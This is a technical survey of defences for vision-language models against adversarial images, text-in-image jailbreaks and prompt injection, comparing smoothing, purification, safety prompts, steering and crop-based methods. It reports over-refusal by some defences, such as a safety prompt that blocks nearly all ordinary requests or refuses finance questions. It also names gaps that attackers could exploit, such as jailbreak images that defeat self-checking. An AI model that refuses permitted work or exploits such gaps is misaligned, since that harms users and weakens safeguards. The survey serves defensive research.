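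A larger $\sigma$ increases the radius only if the classifier still recognises the noisier copies. Ordinary models often don't, so plain smoothing needs a model trained on noisy images. *Certified PEFTSmoothing* (2024) describes denoised smoothing, in which a denoiser cleans each noisy copy before classification, as the practical alternative. The operator must also estimate $p_A$ and $p_B$ from a limited number of copies, so the certificate holds with high probability rather than certainty, as *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) notes. The certificate guarantees only that the label is stable, so if the smoothed classifier labels a clean photograph of a cat "dog", the guarantee applies to that wrong label.

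Voting is also harder with an MLLM because it writes free text. Ten descriptions of the same photograph may all be worded differently, so a defender must sort the answers into classes before counting votes.

Fu and colleagues use the smoothing bound to argue that an attacked image regains its original label once enough noise is added. Their theorem requires the classifier to favour the correct label by a fixed margin at every noise level, even when almost nothing of the picture is left. It also requires much more noise than their method, DiffCAP, uses. For a perturbation of 2/255 on every value of a 224 × 224 image, $\sigma$ would have to exceed 1.3 even with $p_A=0.99$ and $p_B=0.01$. At DiffPure's setting of $t=0.075$, the noise relative to the picture is only about 0.26, and DiffCAP usually stops earlier. The evidence for DiffCAP therefore comes from its experiments rather than the theorem.

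### Masking and voting

SmoothVLM, the defence in *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models Against Patched Visual Prompt Injectors*, uses smoothing to defend against adversarial patches. The attacker may change every pixel inside a small patch by any amount, and the defender does not know where the patch is. SmoothVLM therefore makes several copies of the image and masks random pixels across the whole of each one. A judge model decides whether the attack succeeded on each copy, and SmoothVLM then takes a majority vote, as in *SmoothLLM*.

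The value of the vote depends on how often the attack works on a single copy. If it works on each of ten independent copies with probability $p$, its chance of winning at least six votes is

$$\sum_{k=6}^{10}\binom{10}{k}p^k(1-p)^{10-k}$$

This is about 0.6% for $p=0.2$ but about 85% for $p=0.7$, so at $p=0.7$ the attack succeeds more often against the vote than against a single copy. Voting makes the more likely outcome even more likely, so it helps the defender only if masking already defeats the attack more than half the time.

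The attack's chance of winning the vote also depends on how ties are counted. SmoothVLM's definition requires more than half the votes for the attack to win, but its pseudocode requires only half. With ten copies and $p=0.2$, letting the attack win ties raises its chance from 0.6% to 3.3%. Using an odd number of copies prevents ties.

Fresh random masks make the copies of one attacked image independent, but the calculation is correct only if $p$, here 20%, is the attack's success rate on copies of that image rather than an average over many images. If the attack works on every copy of one image in five and on no copy of the others, the average is still 20%, but voting leaves the attack successful on 20% of the images.

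SmoothVLM's guarantee assumes that masking enough of the patch makes the attack fail with high probability, and that masking the rest of the image does only limited harm. If both assumptions hold, the probability of a successful defence follows from the vote. The first assumption is based on experiments rather than a mathematical property of the model. SmoothVLM's developers collected 300 successful attacks and found that masking the patch reduced the success rate to about 5%. The Gaussian certificate limits only the size of the perturbation, whereas SmoothVLM's guarantee also assumes that masking disrupts it.

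With the complete defence, the attack success rate was between 0% and 5% on LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4. SmoothVLM recovered the original content of the image in 67.3% to 95.0% of cases, so at the lower end the attack usually failed but about a third of the descriptions were still incorrect. In deployment, a defender would not know the attacker's intended output, which the judge compares with each answer. They would have to group answers by meaning instead and hope that the attacked ones form the smaller group.

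### Moving pixels off the grid

Chen, Ouyang and Wu (2026), in *SmoothShift*, found a way to exploit the fragility of attacks that takes less computation. An attacker computes a perturbation for one alignment of the image with the vision encoder's grid of patches. Chen and colleagues changed this alignment by shifting attacked images sideways, wrapping pixels from one edge to the other. On LLaVA-1.5, whose patches are 14 pixels wide, a shift of three pixels corrected an attacked answer but a shift of 14 did not. The longer shift moves the image further but leaves every pixel in the same position within a patch. Two newer open models, Qwen3.5 and InternVL3.5, showed the same pattern, and attacks regained strength at shifts of one and two patch widths.

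SmoothShift therefore smooths the image lightly and then shifts, rotates or rescales it, choosing the operations and their settings at random. It needs no training, second model or extra pass through the defended model. In the table below, the attacker knew the model but not the defence. The questions come from VQAv2, a standard set about everyday photographs.

| Model | Clean, undefended | Clean, SmoothShift | 4/255, undefended | 4/255, SmoothShift |
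|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 76.4% | 75.7% | 30.3% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 80.4% | 79.1% | 14.6% | 73.6% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 75.8% | 74.8% | 34.1% | 71.7% |

Most of the protection comes from the spatial change. On LLaVA-1.5 captions with a perturbation of 4/255, smoothing alone reached a CIDEr score of 65.3, the spatial change alone 94.0 and the two together 101.9. Protection weakens as perturbations grow, and the caption score fell to 61.9 at 32/255. SmoothShift beat all 13 other defences in the main comparison on LLaVA-1.5, but that comparison did not include DiffPure or DiffCAP.

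Chen and colleagues tested F3 and the Energy-Guided Test-Time Transformation (ET3), which Mirza, D'Orazio and colleagues presented in 2026 as a provable defence. ET3 computes an energy from the model's logits, the raw scores behind its output probabilities, and adjusts the image to lower that energy. It hardly affected clean images but gave little protection. At an attack strength of 4/255, ET3 raised LLaVA-1.5's caption score from 15.0 to 23.9 and Qwen3.5's accuracy on VQAv2 from 14.6% to 16.3%. Chen and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but they used the recommended settings for each defence. ET3's proof applies only under certain conditions, and these results suggest that it does not ensure useful protection against strong attacks on current multimodal models.

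### Robustness built into the model

Developers can also train the vision encoder to withstand perturbations, as with Sim-CLIP. Two widely used alternatives are TeCoA and FARE. TeCoA trains CLIP to match attacked images with the correct text labels, while FARE uses no labels and trains CLIP to keep the vectors of attacked images close to the original ones. None of the three methods slows the deployed model.

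In the comparison by Fu and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5 with a FARE encoder had a caption score of 102.4 on clean images and 40.9 on images attacked at 4/255. With TeCoA, the scores were 88.3 and 35.3. DiffCAP, a purifier, scored 116.9 under attack, but the comparison probably favours it because the attacker had the gradients of the model, including the robust encoder, and knew nothing about DiffCAP. Developers can also combine the two kinds of defence. SmoothShift raised the accuracy of TeCoA and FARE classifiers under attack on all eight datasets that Chen and colleagues tried.

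*Q-MLLM*, by Zhao, Li and colleagues, instead changes the architecture, replacing the vector for each image patch with the nearest entry in a learned codebook of 16,000 vectors. A small perturbation often leaves the nearest entry unchanged, in which case it has no effect on the language model. The choice of entry also changes in jumps, which makes gradients much less useful to an attacker. A second codebook, with 128 entries for whole images, works as a detector. If an image is matched to an entry that mostly represents harmful pictures, the system refuses the request.

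*Q-MLLM* resisted every attempt at one perturbation-based jailbreak with no limit on the size of the changes, while LLaVA-1.5 resisted 26.2%. Training took about as long as LLaVA-1.5's, and inference was about 5% slower. But Zhao and colleagues did not test attacks that search without gradients. They also pass approximate gradients through the codebook during training, and an attacker could try the same approximation. The blocked gradient is therefore less secure than the perfect score suggests.

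*Q-MLLM* also resisted 96.6% of FigStep's text-in-image requests. Zhao and colleagues think this is partly because the codebook makes the harmful content less distinct. If so, the codebook may also make harmless text harder to read. Their main tests of ordinary performance used science questions and questions about which objects are in a photograph, and neither focuses on small text.

### Readable text and small print

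Accuracy on TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs, shows how much detail the other defences remove. The table gives LLaVA-1.5-7B's score without each defence before the arrow and with it after the arrow. The first three rows come from Fu and colleagues and the last three from Chen and colleagues. The two studies had different baselines, so only rows from the same study are directly comparable.

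| Defence | Clean images | Attacked images, 4/255 |
|---|---:|---:|
| DiffPure | 37.1% → 20.9% | 0.0% → 22.2% |
| DiffCAP | 37.1% → 28.3% | 0.0% → 28.9% |
| FARE encoder | 37.1% → 27.6% | 0.0% → 10.9% |
| F3 | 48.6% → 31.6% | 10.9% → 21.2% |
| SmoothShift | 48.6% → 45.8% | 10.9% → 42.4% |
| ET3 | 48.6% → 47.7% | 10.9% → 14.4% |

DiffPure reduces LLaVA-1.5's accuracy at reading text in harmless images by over two-fifths, but reduces its accuracy on general questions by only about a tenth. Letters a few pixels high are about as fine as the patterns that purifiers are meant to erase. Newer models can lose more accuracy because they read text better to begin with. F3 lowered Qwen3.5's accuracy on clean TextVQA images from 71.1% to 36.9%, whereas SmoothShift lowered it to 66.9%.

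Documents and charts are a particular problem for DiffPure. Zhang and colleagues point out that a diffusion model trained on one kind of image often distorts other kinds, and that its fixed output size works poorly with models that use variable resolution. An operator whose users mostly upload invoices would therefore learn little from results on photographs.

None of these image-cleaning methods reliably removes an attack written in readable text. A good purifier should preserve such text because it is part of the scene, like the "teapot" note on the mug. A purifier may erase very small lettering, but it can't single out the attacker's words. If it blurs the line on the menu that tells the model to recommend the soup, it also blurs the allergy warnings printed in the same size.

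## Can changing the prompt or the answer defeat an attack?

Purification leaves readable text in place, so a defender who wants to stop a request written in an image has to act on the prompt, the model's internal computation or the answer instead. Most of these methods target jailbreaks, and they succeed when the model refuses or says something harmless. They do little for someone who asks an innocent question about a tampered road sign.

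### A safety instruction before the question

Wang and colleagues varied the wording of *AdaShield*'s fixed safety prompt to measure the effect of each part. On CogVLM, FigStep's success rate rose from 0% to 81% when the prompt told the model not to engage with dangerous content but no longer told it to reply "I am sorry". Part of that increase may come from the scoring, which searched the answers for stock refusal phrases. Without the prompt's final line, which tells the model to carry out harmless instructions, CogVLM's score fell from 45.9 to 14.3 on MM-Vet, a benchmark of ordinary visual tasks.

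A single prompt can't give specific rules for every kind of request, so the team also built an adaptive version. A second language model, the defender, writes a safety prompt for a known malicious request. If the target model still complies, the defender uses the failed prompt and the answer to write a new prompt. The system stores prompts that also work on a few other requests, each with the request it was written for. When a user sends a new request, the system uses CLIP to find the most similar stored request and puts the matching prompt before the user's text. If no stored request is similar enough, the system adds no prompt.

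The table shows results with no defence, then with the fixed prompt, then with the adaptive version. MM-SafetyBench pairs harmless-sounding text with an image of something harmful. A GPT model judged whether each attack had succeeded.

| Model | MM-SafetyBench attacks that succeed | FigStep attacks that succeed | MM-Vet score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 67.7% → 20.6% → 15.4% | 87.2% → 35.6% → 22.3% | 36.8 → 35.2 → 36.3 |
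| CogVLM | 71.8% → 9.1% → 1.4% | 62.7% → 0% → 0% | 50.0 → 45.9 → 51.0 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 23.9% → 0% → 0% | 3.3% → 0% → 0% | 14.8 → 1.4 → 13.9 |

On MiniGPT-v2, the fixed prompt stopped every attack but also blocked nearly all other requests. The adaptive version avoids most of this damage, presumably because few MM-Vet questions resemble the malicious requests in the pool. Users whose questions resemble them may fare worse. One of the learned prompts tells the model to begin with "I am sorry" and refuse to make any suggestion when a question concerns finance, so someone who uploads a pension statement could easily trigger a refusal.

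AdaShield serves only against structure-based jailbreaks. Its prompts give the model no help in seeing past a perturbation.

### Replacing the image with a caption

A model that refuses a typed request may comply when the same request comes with a picture, even an irrelevant one. In *Eyes Closed, Safety On*, Gou, Chen and colleagues (2024) paired harmful typed requests with harmless images that the model didn't need to answer them. Four of the five models gave a harmless reply only about 20% of the time. Without the images, all five did so nearly 100% of the time. The models were also good at recognising their own unsafe answers, and two of them classified over 95% correctly.

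Their method, ECSO, uses both findings. For a model $F$, an image $v$ and a question $x$, it works as follows:

1. The model writes a draft answer, $\tilde y=F(v,x)$.
2. The same model judges whether the draft is harmful. If not, the user receives the draft.
3. If the draft is harmful, the model writes a caption $c$ that describes the image with the question in mind.
4. The model answers the question again from the caption alone, under an instruction to be harmless and ethical.

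Showing the model the question in step 3 keeps details that a general caption might omit. When a user asked about the positions of two elephants, the question-aware caption included their positions and led to the right answer, while a general caption led to a wrong one.

On LLaVA-1.5-7B, ECSO raised the share of harmless answers by 37.6 points, to 86.4%, for MM-SafetyBench images that combine a picture with text. These figures are averages over 8 of the benchmark's 13 categories, because even text-only models did poorly on the others. On ordinary benchmarks, the five models wrongly flagged between 0% and 4.6% of their own drafts. Their scores hardly changed, partly because the models still give an answer after a false alarm.

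When the harmful request was in the typed text, ECSO raised LLaVA's share of harmless responses from about 20% to 91.8%. The share was still 85.6% when Gou and colleagues left the image in alongside the caption, so most of the gain must have come from the caption and the safety instruction rather than from removing the image. Removing the image mattered more when the image itself carried the request.

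ECSO defends against jailbreaks, so it checks whether the model's draft answer is harmful, not whether it is correct. If a perturbed image of a cat makes the model write "a dog on a sofa", the draft is harmless and goes straight to the user. Even if the check flagged the draft, the model would write its caption from the same perturbed image and could repeat the error.

### Choosing the answer sentence by sentence

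ECSO relies on the attacked model to check its own answers. *ETA* (Ding, Li and Zhang, 2024) uses two outside checks instead. The first uses CLIP to compare the image with a text listing unsafe categories, and flags the image if their similarity is at least 0.16. The second uses a reward model, trained to score answers as people would, and flags the draft answer if its score is 0.06 or lower.

ETA replaces the draft only if both checks flag a problem. Ding and colleagues found that this rule gave the best balance between safety and usefulness. But a harmful request with an innocuous holiday photograph passes the image check, so the user gets the draft however harmful it is.

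When both checks flag a problem, ETA starts a new answer with the words "As an AI assistant,". The opening of an answer strongly influences what follows, and this one makes a refusal more likely. But models often refuse in the first sentence and then continue with "However" and the forbidden content. ETA therefore generates five candidates for every sentence and keeps the one with the highest score:

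$$S(x_I,O_i)=\alpha_i\,\max\{\cos(\mathcal{C}_I(x_I),\mathcal{C}_T(O_i)),\,0\}+S_{\text{post}}(O_{\le i})$$

The first term rewards relevance, using CLIP's vectors for the image $x_I$ and the candidate sentence $O_i$. The second is the reward model's score for the answer up to that point. The relevance weight $\alpha_i$ is 0 for the first sentence and $1/i$ for later ones.

The fixed opening and the search reduce unsafe answers more together than either does alone. On SPA-VL, a set of harmful requests with images, LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe answers 46.0% of the time. The opening alone reduced this to 30.9%, the search alone to 32.1%, and the two together to 17.0%. Dropping the relevance term barely changed safety but lowered GPT-4's average helpfulness rating from 8.50 to 8.38 out of 10.

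Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *GuardAlign*, keep ETA's opening words but drop the search. They argue that one CLIP score for a whole image misses a small unsafe detail in a busy scene. GuardAlign therefore divides the image into patches and compares these with several wordings of each unsafe category. It uses optimal transport, a method that finds the cheapest way to match two sets of items. Each patch $m$ receives the score

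$$d(m)=\sum_{i,n}T_i(m,n)\,\big(1-\cos(\mathbf{x}^m,\mathbf{z}_i^n)\big)$$

where $T_i(m,n)$ is the amount of patch $m$ that the cheapest plan matches with wording $n$ of category $i$, and $\mathbf{x}^m$ and $\mathbf{z}_i^n$ are their CLIP vectors. GuardAlign blacks out patches that score 0.42 or less. It then strengthens the model's attention to the safety opening in the middle layers, so that the opening still has an effect late in the answer.

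It is unclear how GuardAlign weights patches that clearly match one category. The paper's text gives them more weight, but its formula gives them less. The amounts matched from a patch add up to its weight, so a lightly weighted patch scores low and GuardAlign is more likely to black it out.

Zhu and colleagues compare the three methods on seven models. The table shows the share of unsafe answers from LLaVA-1.5-13B.

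| Test | No defence | ECSO | ETA | GuardAlign |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SPA-VL | 40.8% | 15.5% | 15.1% | 11.4% |
| MM-SafetyBench, picture and text | 41.0% | 13.8% | 11.7% | 9.8% |
| FigStep | 61.6% | 15.0% | 22.6% | 14.3% |
| FigStep with an adversarial text suffix | 66.4% | 37.2% | 20.8% | 16.3% |
| Adversarial image and text | 100% | 95.0% | 12.5% | 6.5% |

ECSO almost completely fails in the last row. A likely reason is that it has the attacked model judge its own draft while the adversarial image is still in the input. ETA avoids this weakness by using outside checks.

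GuardAlign's lead over ETA is less certain. For at least four of the seven models, the ECSO and ETA figures are identical to those in *ETA*, so Zhu and colleagues probably copied them rather than rerunning the methods. In the last row, every figure except GuardAlign's 6.5% is a multiple of 2.5%, as expected from 40 prompts, so GuardAlign's result may come from a different number of trials.

GuardAlign is also faster than ETA on harmful requests, which make ETA search more often. On ordinary benchmarks, ETA rarely started a search and added only about 0.1 seconds per answer. On the harmful requests in SPA-VL, it lengthened the total running time from 37 minutes to two and a half hours, while GuardAlign took 42 minutes. A service using ETA would do the most work when under attack, and someone could send harmful requests just to raise its costs.

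Both methods are for jailbreaks. They look for unsafe subjects in the image, and a misread road sign has none.

### Cleaning both inputs and learning a suffix

*BlueSuffix* (Zhao, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) combines DiffPure's image purification with two changes to the text. First, a language model such as GPT-4o rewrites the request in more detail without changing its meaning, which often makes a disguised harmful request easier for the defended model to recognise. Then a fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, appends a short suffix as a hint or reminder.

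The team trained the suffix generator $\pi$ by reinforcement learning. For a rewritten request $\hat x_t$, it writes a suffix $s$, the defended model answers with $y$, and a judge model gives a reward $R(y)$ of 1 for a harmless answer and 0 for a harmful one. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi(\cdot|\hat x_t)}\big[R(y)-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi(\cdot|\hat x_t)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|\hat x_t))\big]$$

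where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original GPT-2. The second term penalises suffixes that are very unlike what GPT-2 would write. Without it, the generator might settle on one phrase and repeat it for every request.

The main test used BAP, an attack that perturbs the image and rewrites the request. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, BlueSuffix cut BAP's success rate from 61.0% to 4.7%. The rate was 22.6% with the suffix alone and 18.2% with only the image and text purifiers, so the combination is much stronger than either part. The suffix generator had trained on BAP attacks covering the same 13 topics, which could have inflated the result, but the rate also fell from 80.2% to 7.1% on RedTeam-2K, a separate collection of requests. When Zhao and colleagues imitated an attacker who knows the defence by running BAP again on the cleaned prompts, its success rate rose only to 5.6%.

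Purification's effect on honest users is harder to judge. The share of harmless prompts that LLaVA answered properly fell from 81.6% to 78.0%, but those 500 prompts came from a benchmark of text instructions, and the team attached a harmless image to each. A model can answer such prompts without using the image, so the test can't show whether purification made a label or chart unreadable.

The learned suffix also defends only against jailbreaks. If the model describes a cat as a dog, the answer is harmless and so receives the full reward. The image purifier may correct that mistake, but the reward does not train the suffix generator to do so.

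### Steering the hidden states

Activation steering changes the model's computation without changing the prompt or image. Developers run the model on two contrasting sets of inputs, such as requests it refuses and requests it answers, and subtract one set's average hidden state from the other's. The difference is a direction in the space of hidden states. Adding or subtracting this direction at one layer as the model runs can make a refusal more likely.

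Researchers have proposed several such directions, mostly testing each on its own and often on one model. Yin, Bodin and colleagues (2026), in *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models*, compared three of them:

- **Image shift:** the average change in the hidden state when a harmless image accompanies a prompt.
- **Refusal direction:** the difference between text prompts that the model refuses and those it answers.
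- **Attack-specific direction:** the average shift caused by jailbreak images minus the shift caused by harmless ones.

They also tested a written instruction to ignore the image and, as a control, subtracting a random direction. The control matters because any large disturbance might disrupt a jailbreak. For the image shift, the steered hidden state is

$$\tilde h(x)=h(x)-\|\Delta h(x)\|\,u$$

where $\Delta h(x)$ is the change that a harmless image causes for prompt $x$, and $u$ is the average direction of that change. The other directions replace $u$ but keep the same length, so any difference in the results comes from the direction alone.

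The audit covered five models at three layers each, with 47 to 65 jailbreak prompts for each of the 15 combinations. In the test at the middle layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B, the model refused every prompt without an image but only 15.9% with a jailbreak image. Subtracting the image shift raised refusals to 61.9%, while subtracting a random direction left them at 15.9%. Subtracting the image shift was clearly more effective than subtracting a random direction in 13 of the 15 combinations, or in 11 after correcting for multiple comparisons. It was more effective in later layers than in early ones.

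The next table compares all five candidates, with results averaged over the 15 combinations. MMBench is a multiple-choice benchmark of ordinary visual questions, and differences below about two points are within the noise.

| Defence | Gain in refusals (points) | Loss on MMBench (points) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Instruction to ignore the image | 26.7 | 1.4 |
| Attack-specific direction | 25.9 | 0.6 |
| Image shift | 21.9 | 0.1 |
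| Refusal direction | 17.1 | 0.1 |
| Random direction | −1.0 | 0.7 |

A plain one-sentence instruction in the prompt therefore did at least as well on average as any of the three directions. The best method varied by model. The instruction worked best on Qwen2.5-VL, and the attack-specific direction worked best on the smaller Qwen2-VL. On Pixtral, the image shift had the best trade-off, and the instruction lowered its MMBench score by about four points. Directions also didn't transfer between models. LLaVA-1.5-13B and Pixtral use hidden states of the same size, but their image shifts are almost perpendicular, and using one model's direction on the other recovered essentially no refusals.

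The size of the benefit depends heavily on how one counts refusals. Yin and colleagues mainly looked for refusal phrases at the very start of the answer. By that measure, the image shift gained 41 points on average in the separate test against random directions. When a language model judged the answers instead, it rated 81% to 95% of the undefended models' answers to jailbreaks as refusals, and the gain shrank to 8 points. The random direction still gained nothing, so the effect is real, but the phrase count may greatly overstate how many harmful answers steering prevents.

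The test also assumed an attacker who doesn't adapt to the defence. All three directions are useful only against jailbreaks, since more refusals don't help a user who asked an innocent question. Subtracting the image shift moves the model towards its behaviour without an image, which is a poor basis for tasks that depend on the image, such as reading a road sign.

### Getting the right answer back

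In *Defending LVLMs Against Vision Attacks Through Partial-Perception Supervision*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) try to correct misread images. Cropping an image often removes or breaks an attack, but it also removes context, so a vote among answers to cropped images worsens performance in ordinary use. Their method, DPS, treats those answers as hints instead of votes.

DPS makes three crops: one from the centre, one from a random place and one chosen by a model to show the main subject. The model describes each crop and answers the question from it. DPS then summarises these answers and gives them to the model with the full image and the original question. In one example, a picture of an Abyssinian cat contained a sentence calling it a Somali, and the model initially gave that answer. The model identified an Abyssinian from two of the crops but could not identify the breed from the third,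 which showed only fur. After receiving the summary of these answers, it changed its answer to Abyssinian.

Zhou and colleagues describe the effect with a formula. For an attacked image $x'$ and the text $T_c$ from the crops, the probability of an answer $T$ becomes proportional to

$$P(T\mid x')\,\phi(T,T_c)$$

where $\phi$ measures how well the answer agrees with the crops. Suppose an attacked model gives "dog" a probability of 0.8 and "cat" 0.2, and the crops agree with "cat" at 0.9 and "dog" at 0.1. The products are 0.08 and 0.18, so "cat" now has a probability of 69%. But if the attack survives in the crops and the agreement scores are reversed, the probability of "dog" rises to 97%. DPS never computes $\phi$. It relies on the model to weigh the hints in roughly this way, and Zhou and colleagues found that models changed their answers more readily when an image had been attacked.

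The table gives the average success rate of misleading images under five defences. SmoothVLM is the masking-and-voting method, and MLLM-Protector rewrites answers it classifies as harmful.

| Model | MLLM-Protector | ECSO | "Think step by step" | SmoothVLM | DPS |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen-VL-Plus | 98% | 89% | 78% | 91% | 31% |
| GPT-4o-Mini | 100% | 100% | 86% | 76% | 39% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 96% | 74% | 88% | 39% |

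MLLM-Protector and ECSO barely help because they are designed to catch harmful answers, and a wrong cat breed is not harmful. Both did well in the paper's jailbreak tests, where they kept attack success rates between 13% and 18%.

Zhou and colleagues report that their method, DPS, cut the average attack success rate by 76.3% across misleading images and jailbreaks. They kept only attacks that had already worked on the undefended model, so the starting rate was 100%, and some of those attacks might have failed on a second try even without a defence. This can't explain much of the drop on the three models in the table, where 94% to 100% of the attacks in each dataset still worked with MLLM-Protector in place. On a fourth model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, only 65% to 73% still worked with MLLM-Protector. DPS lowered the rates on that model to between 16% and 35%, but part of that drop was probably chance.

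Two of the three misleading datasets add a false label to the image. DPS is especially well suited to these because it has GPT-4o-Mini find any text and exclude it from the main-subject crop. This could hurt performance when the user's question is about the text. On MM-Vet's reading tasks, Qwen-VL-Plus fell from 56.4 to 50.4, although the other two models' scores did not fall. Overall MM-Vet scores fell by 1.0 to 2.5 points with DPS, compared with 10 to 17 points with SmoothVLM.

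To defend against jailbreaks, Zhou and colleagues change the final prompt to warn the model about harmful topics, then use a text-only language model to rewrite any harmful answer. With both steps, attack success rates fell to 4% or 5%. The rewriting step contributed much of the reduction on Qwen-VL-Plus, where the rate without it was 27%.

DPS needs about five queries per request, or six with the rewriting step. On one set of misleading images, it took 71 seconds per request, compared with 12 seconds for ECSO. It also fails if the attack appears in every crop. The six datasets include no prompt injections, so it is unknown whether DPS would help with the menu. A model given a crop without the small print would list the dishes correctly, but it would still read the instruction to recommend the soup when given the full image.

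## How can a detector and a mitigation be compared fairly?

Papers on detectors usually report accuracy or AUROC, while papers on mitigation report attack success rates. These figures aren't comparable, because a detection rate also counts attacks that the model would have refused anyway.

*MMJ-Bench* (Weng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) measured both the detection rate and the attack success rate for JailGuard, the detector that compares a model's answers across altered copies of an input. It used 200 harmful requests and had the model refuse whenever JailGuard flagged an input. On the open model Qwen-VL, JailGuard detected 85% of the attacks made with one kind of optimised image, yet the attack success rate fell only from 9% to 4%, or from 18 requests to 8. JailGuard therefore missed 15% of all attempts but apparently 44% of the ones that worked. The other perturbation-based attacks on Qwen-VL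 show the same pattern. A likely reason is that JailGuard also flags an input when the model refuses every altered copy, so its detection rate includes attacks that had already failed.

### Three costs at one setting

A fairer comparison runs both defences on the same requests and counts the harm let through, the harmless requests spoiled and the time added. Let $\pi$ be the share of requests that are attacks, $a$ the attack success rate with the defence running, $u$ the share of harmless requests that the defence spoils, and $t$ the average time it adds to a request. Over $N$ requests, the three costs are

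$$H=N\pi a,\qquad U=N(1-\pi)u,\qquad T=Nt$$

All three measurements must come from one operating point, meaning the same threshold, number of copies or amount of noise. If a paper reports attack success rate at a strict threshold and utility at a lenient one, no operator can obtain both results at once.

Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 100 are attacks. A detector that catches 90% of attacks with a false positive rate of 1% stops 90 attacks and flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless requests. Fewer than 1% of the flagged requests are attacks. The detector is 99.0% accurate, which is lower than the 99.99% accuracy of a detector that never flags anything.

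A mitigation used in place of the detector might also defeat 90 attacks but make every harmless answer 1% worse. The total loss is again equivalent to 9,999 answers, but it is spread over 999,900 requests. If the requests are for descriptions of holiday photographs, hardly anyone would notice. But if they are for invoice totals and the mitigation makes the model misread one in a hundred, 9,999 users get a wrong number and, unlike users who receive a refusal, have no reason to suspect it.

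The rarity of attacks therefore makes both strategies look worse. In this example, each strategy spoils about 111 harmless answers for every attack it stops. If a tenth of the requests were attacks, the detector would stop 90,000 of them and flag 9,000 harmless requests, or one for every ten attacks it stops. Rare attacks hurt detection more than mitigation only when the operator acts on the flags, for instance by suspending accounts, because over 99% of the flagged requests in the first example are harmless.

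Benchmark scores allow a rough conversion between a mitigation's accuracy loss and a detector's false positive rate. SmoothShift, the method that moves an image off the encoder's grid, lowered LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on everyday photographs by 0.7 points out of 76.4, a loss of about 7,000 correct answers per million harmless requests. A detector blocks right and wrong answers alike, so it would lose as many correct answers at a false positive rate of about 0.9%. For questions about text in photographs, where SmoothShift lowered accuracy by 2.8 points out of 48.6, the equivalent rate is about 5.8%. The better choice can therefore depend on what users upload. The net drop in accuracy may also understate how many correct answers became wrong, since some wrong answers become right by chance.

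Summary scores for detectors do not provide these costs. *SelfGuard* (Jing, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports AUROC and the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which averages precision over all levels of recall. One detector in the comparison, a LLaVA-1.5 model fine-tuned on safety examples, had an AUROC of 0.505 on each of three jailbreak benchmarks, so it was practically guessing. Its AUPRC was 0.76 on MM-SafetyBench, 0.59 on JailBreakV-28K and 0.33 on FigStep. These differences probably arise because the precision of a detector that guesses is roughly the share of attacks in the test. In traffic with 100 attacks per million requests, the same detector would have an AUPRC near 0.0001.

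### How much time do defences add?

Counting calls to a model gives a first estimate of how much time a defense takes. According to *Blind, Not Weak* (2026), a guard on the prompt adds one call to the guard. ECSO, which has the model check its own draft, makes one to four calls to the main model. Semantic smoothing needs ten calls to other models. The paper's figures in seconds measure throughput, the total running time divided by the number of prompts. They don't show how long one user waits, because the system processes prompts in parallel.

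*Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) measures how much a defence that includes a harmfulness detector slows each request. The time per request rose from 0.74 to 0.87 seconds (17.6%) on the smallest Qwen3-VL model and from 2.86 to 3.13 seconds (9.4%) on the largest. The paper attributes the smaller percentage on the largest model to the detector's nearly constant overhead, but the added time roughly doubled, from 0.13 to 0.27 seconds.

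A fast detector can also be too inaccurate to be useful. *Preventing Robotic Jailbreaking via Multimodal Domain Adaptation* (2025) tested vision-language models as jailbreak detectors for robots. The 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL took as little as one to three seconds per camera frame, but their accuracy was about 0% to 20%. Larger models were reliable but too slow for practical use.

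Running the model on several copies takes far longer than a single check. Nutfullin, Evgrafov and Namiot (2026), in *When the Defense Writes the Refusal*, found that a vote over five noisy copies of each image took 5.45 to 12.76 times as long as undefended processing. They measured the time to process a batch, not how long a user would wait for a response.

The mix of queries also affects average times. *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?* (2025) gives separate averages for harmful and harmless queries. A system prompt combining a reminder to be responsible with demonstrations reduced the time for harmful queries from 3.51 to 2.98 seconds, presumably because refusals are short, but increased the time for harmless ones from 3.56 to 3.98 seconds. This defence would seem to save a little time in a test with equal numbers of each, such as the 50 harmless and 50 malicious queries that *DefenSee*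 (2025) used for its timings. In ordinary traffic, where nearly all queries are harmless, it would make nearly every user wait about 12% longer.

### Detectors and mitigations on the same tests

Weng and colleagues tested six attacks and four defences on six open models. Besides JailGuard, the defences included CIDER, which compares an image with a denoised copy, and the adaptive version of AdaShield, which adds a safety prompt. The table gives averages over the six models. The perturbed images have a budget of 16/255, and the last column gives the score out of 100 on MM-Vet, the benchmark of ordinary visual tasks.

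| Defence | FigStep attacks that succeed | Perturbed images that succeed | MM-Vet |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 25.1% | 36.5% | 29.8 |
| JailGuard (detector) | 12.0% | 24.1% | 18.4 |
| CIDER (detector) | not tested | 4.3% | 19.4 |
| AdaShield, adaptive (mitigation) | 0.9% | not tested | 29.5 |

The fourth defence, VLGuard, fine-tunes the model on safety examples. On the four models where the team could apply it, VLGuard reduced FigStep's success rate from 31.3% to 8.5% and the perturbed images' success rate from 33.1% to 2.6%, without lowering the average MM-Vet score.

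Weng and colleagues conclude that detectors reduce utility while the two mitigations have little effect or even help. The averages fit this conclusion but hide one large exception. AdaShield halved LLaVA-1.5's MM-Vet score, from 30.6 to 15.2, while JailGuard lowered it only to 28.5. AdaShield's developers had found almost no loss on a larger version of LLaVA-1.5. Other thresholds would have given the detectors different results, so the benchmark can support a claim only about these two detectors at these thresholds, on models from 2023 and early 2024.

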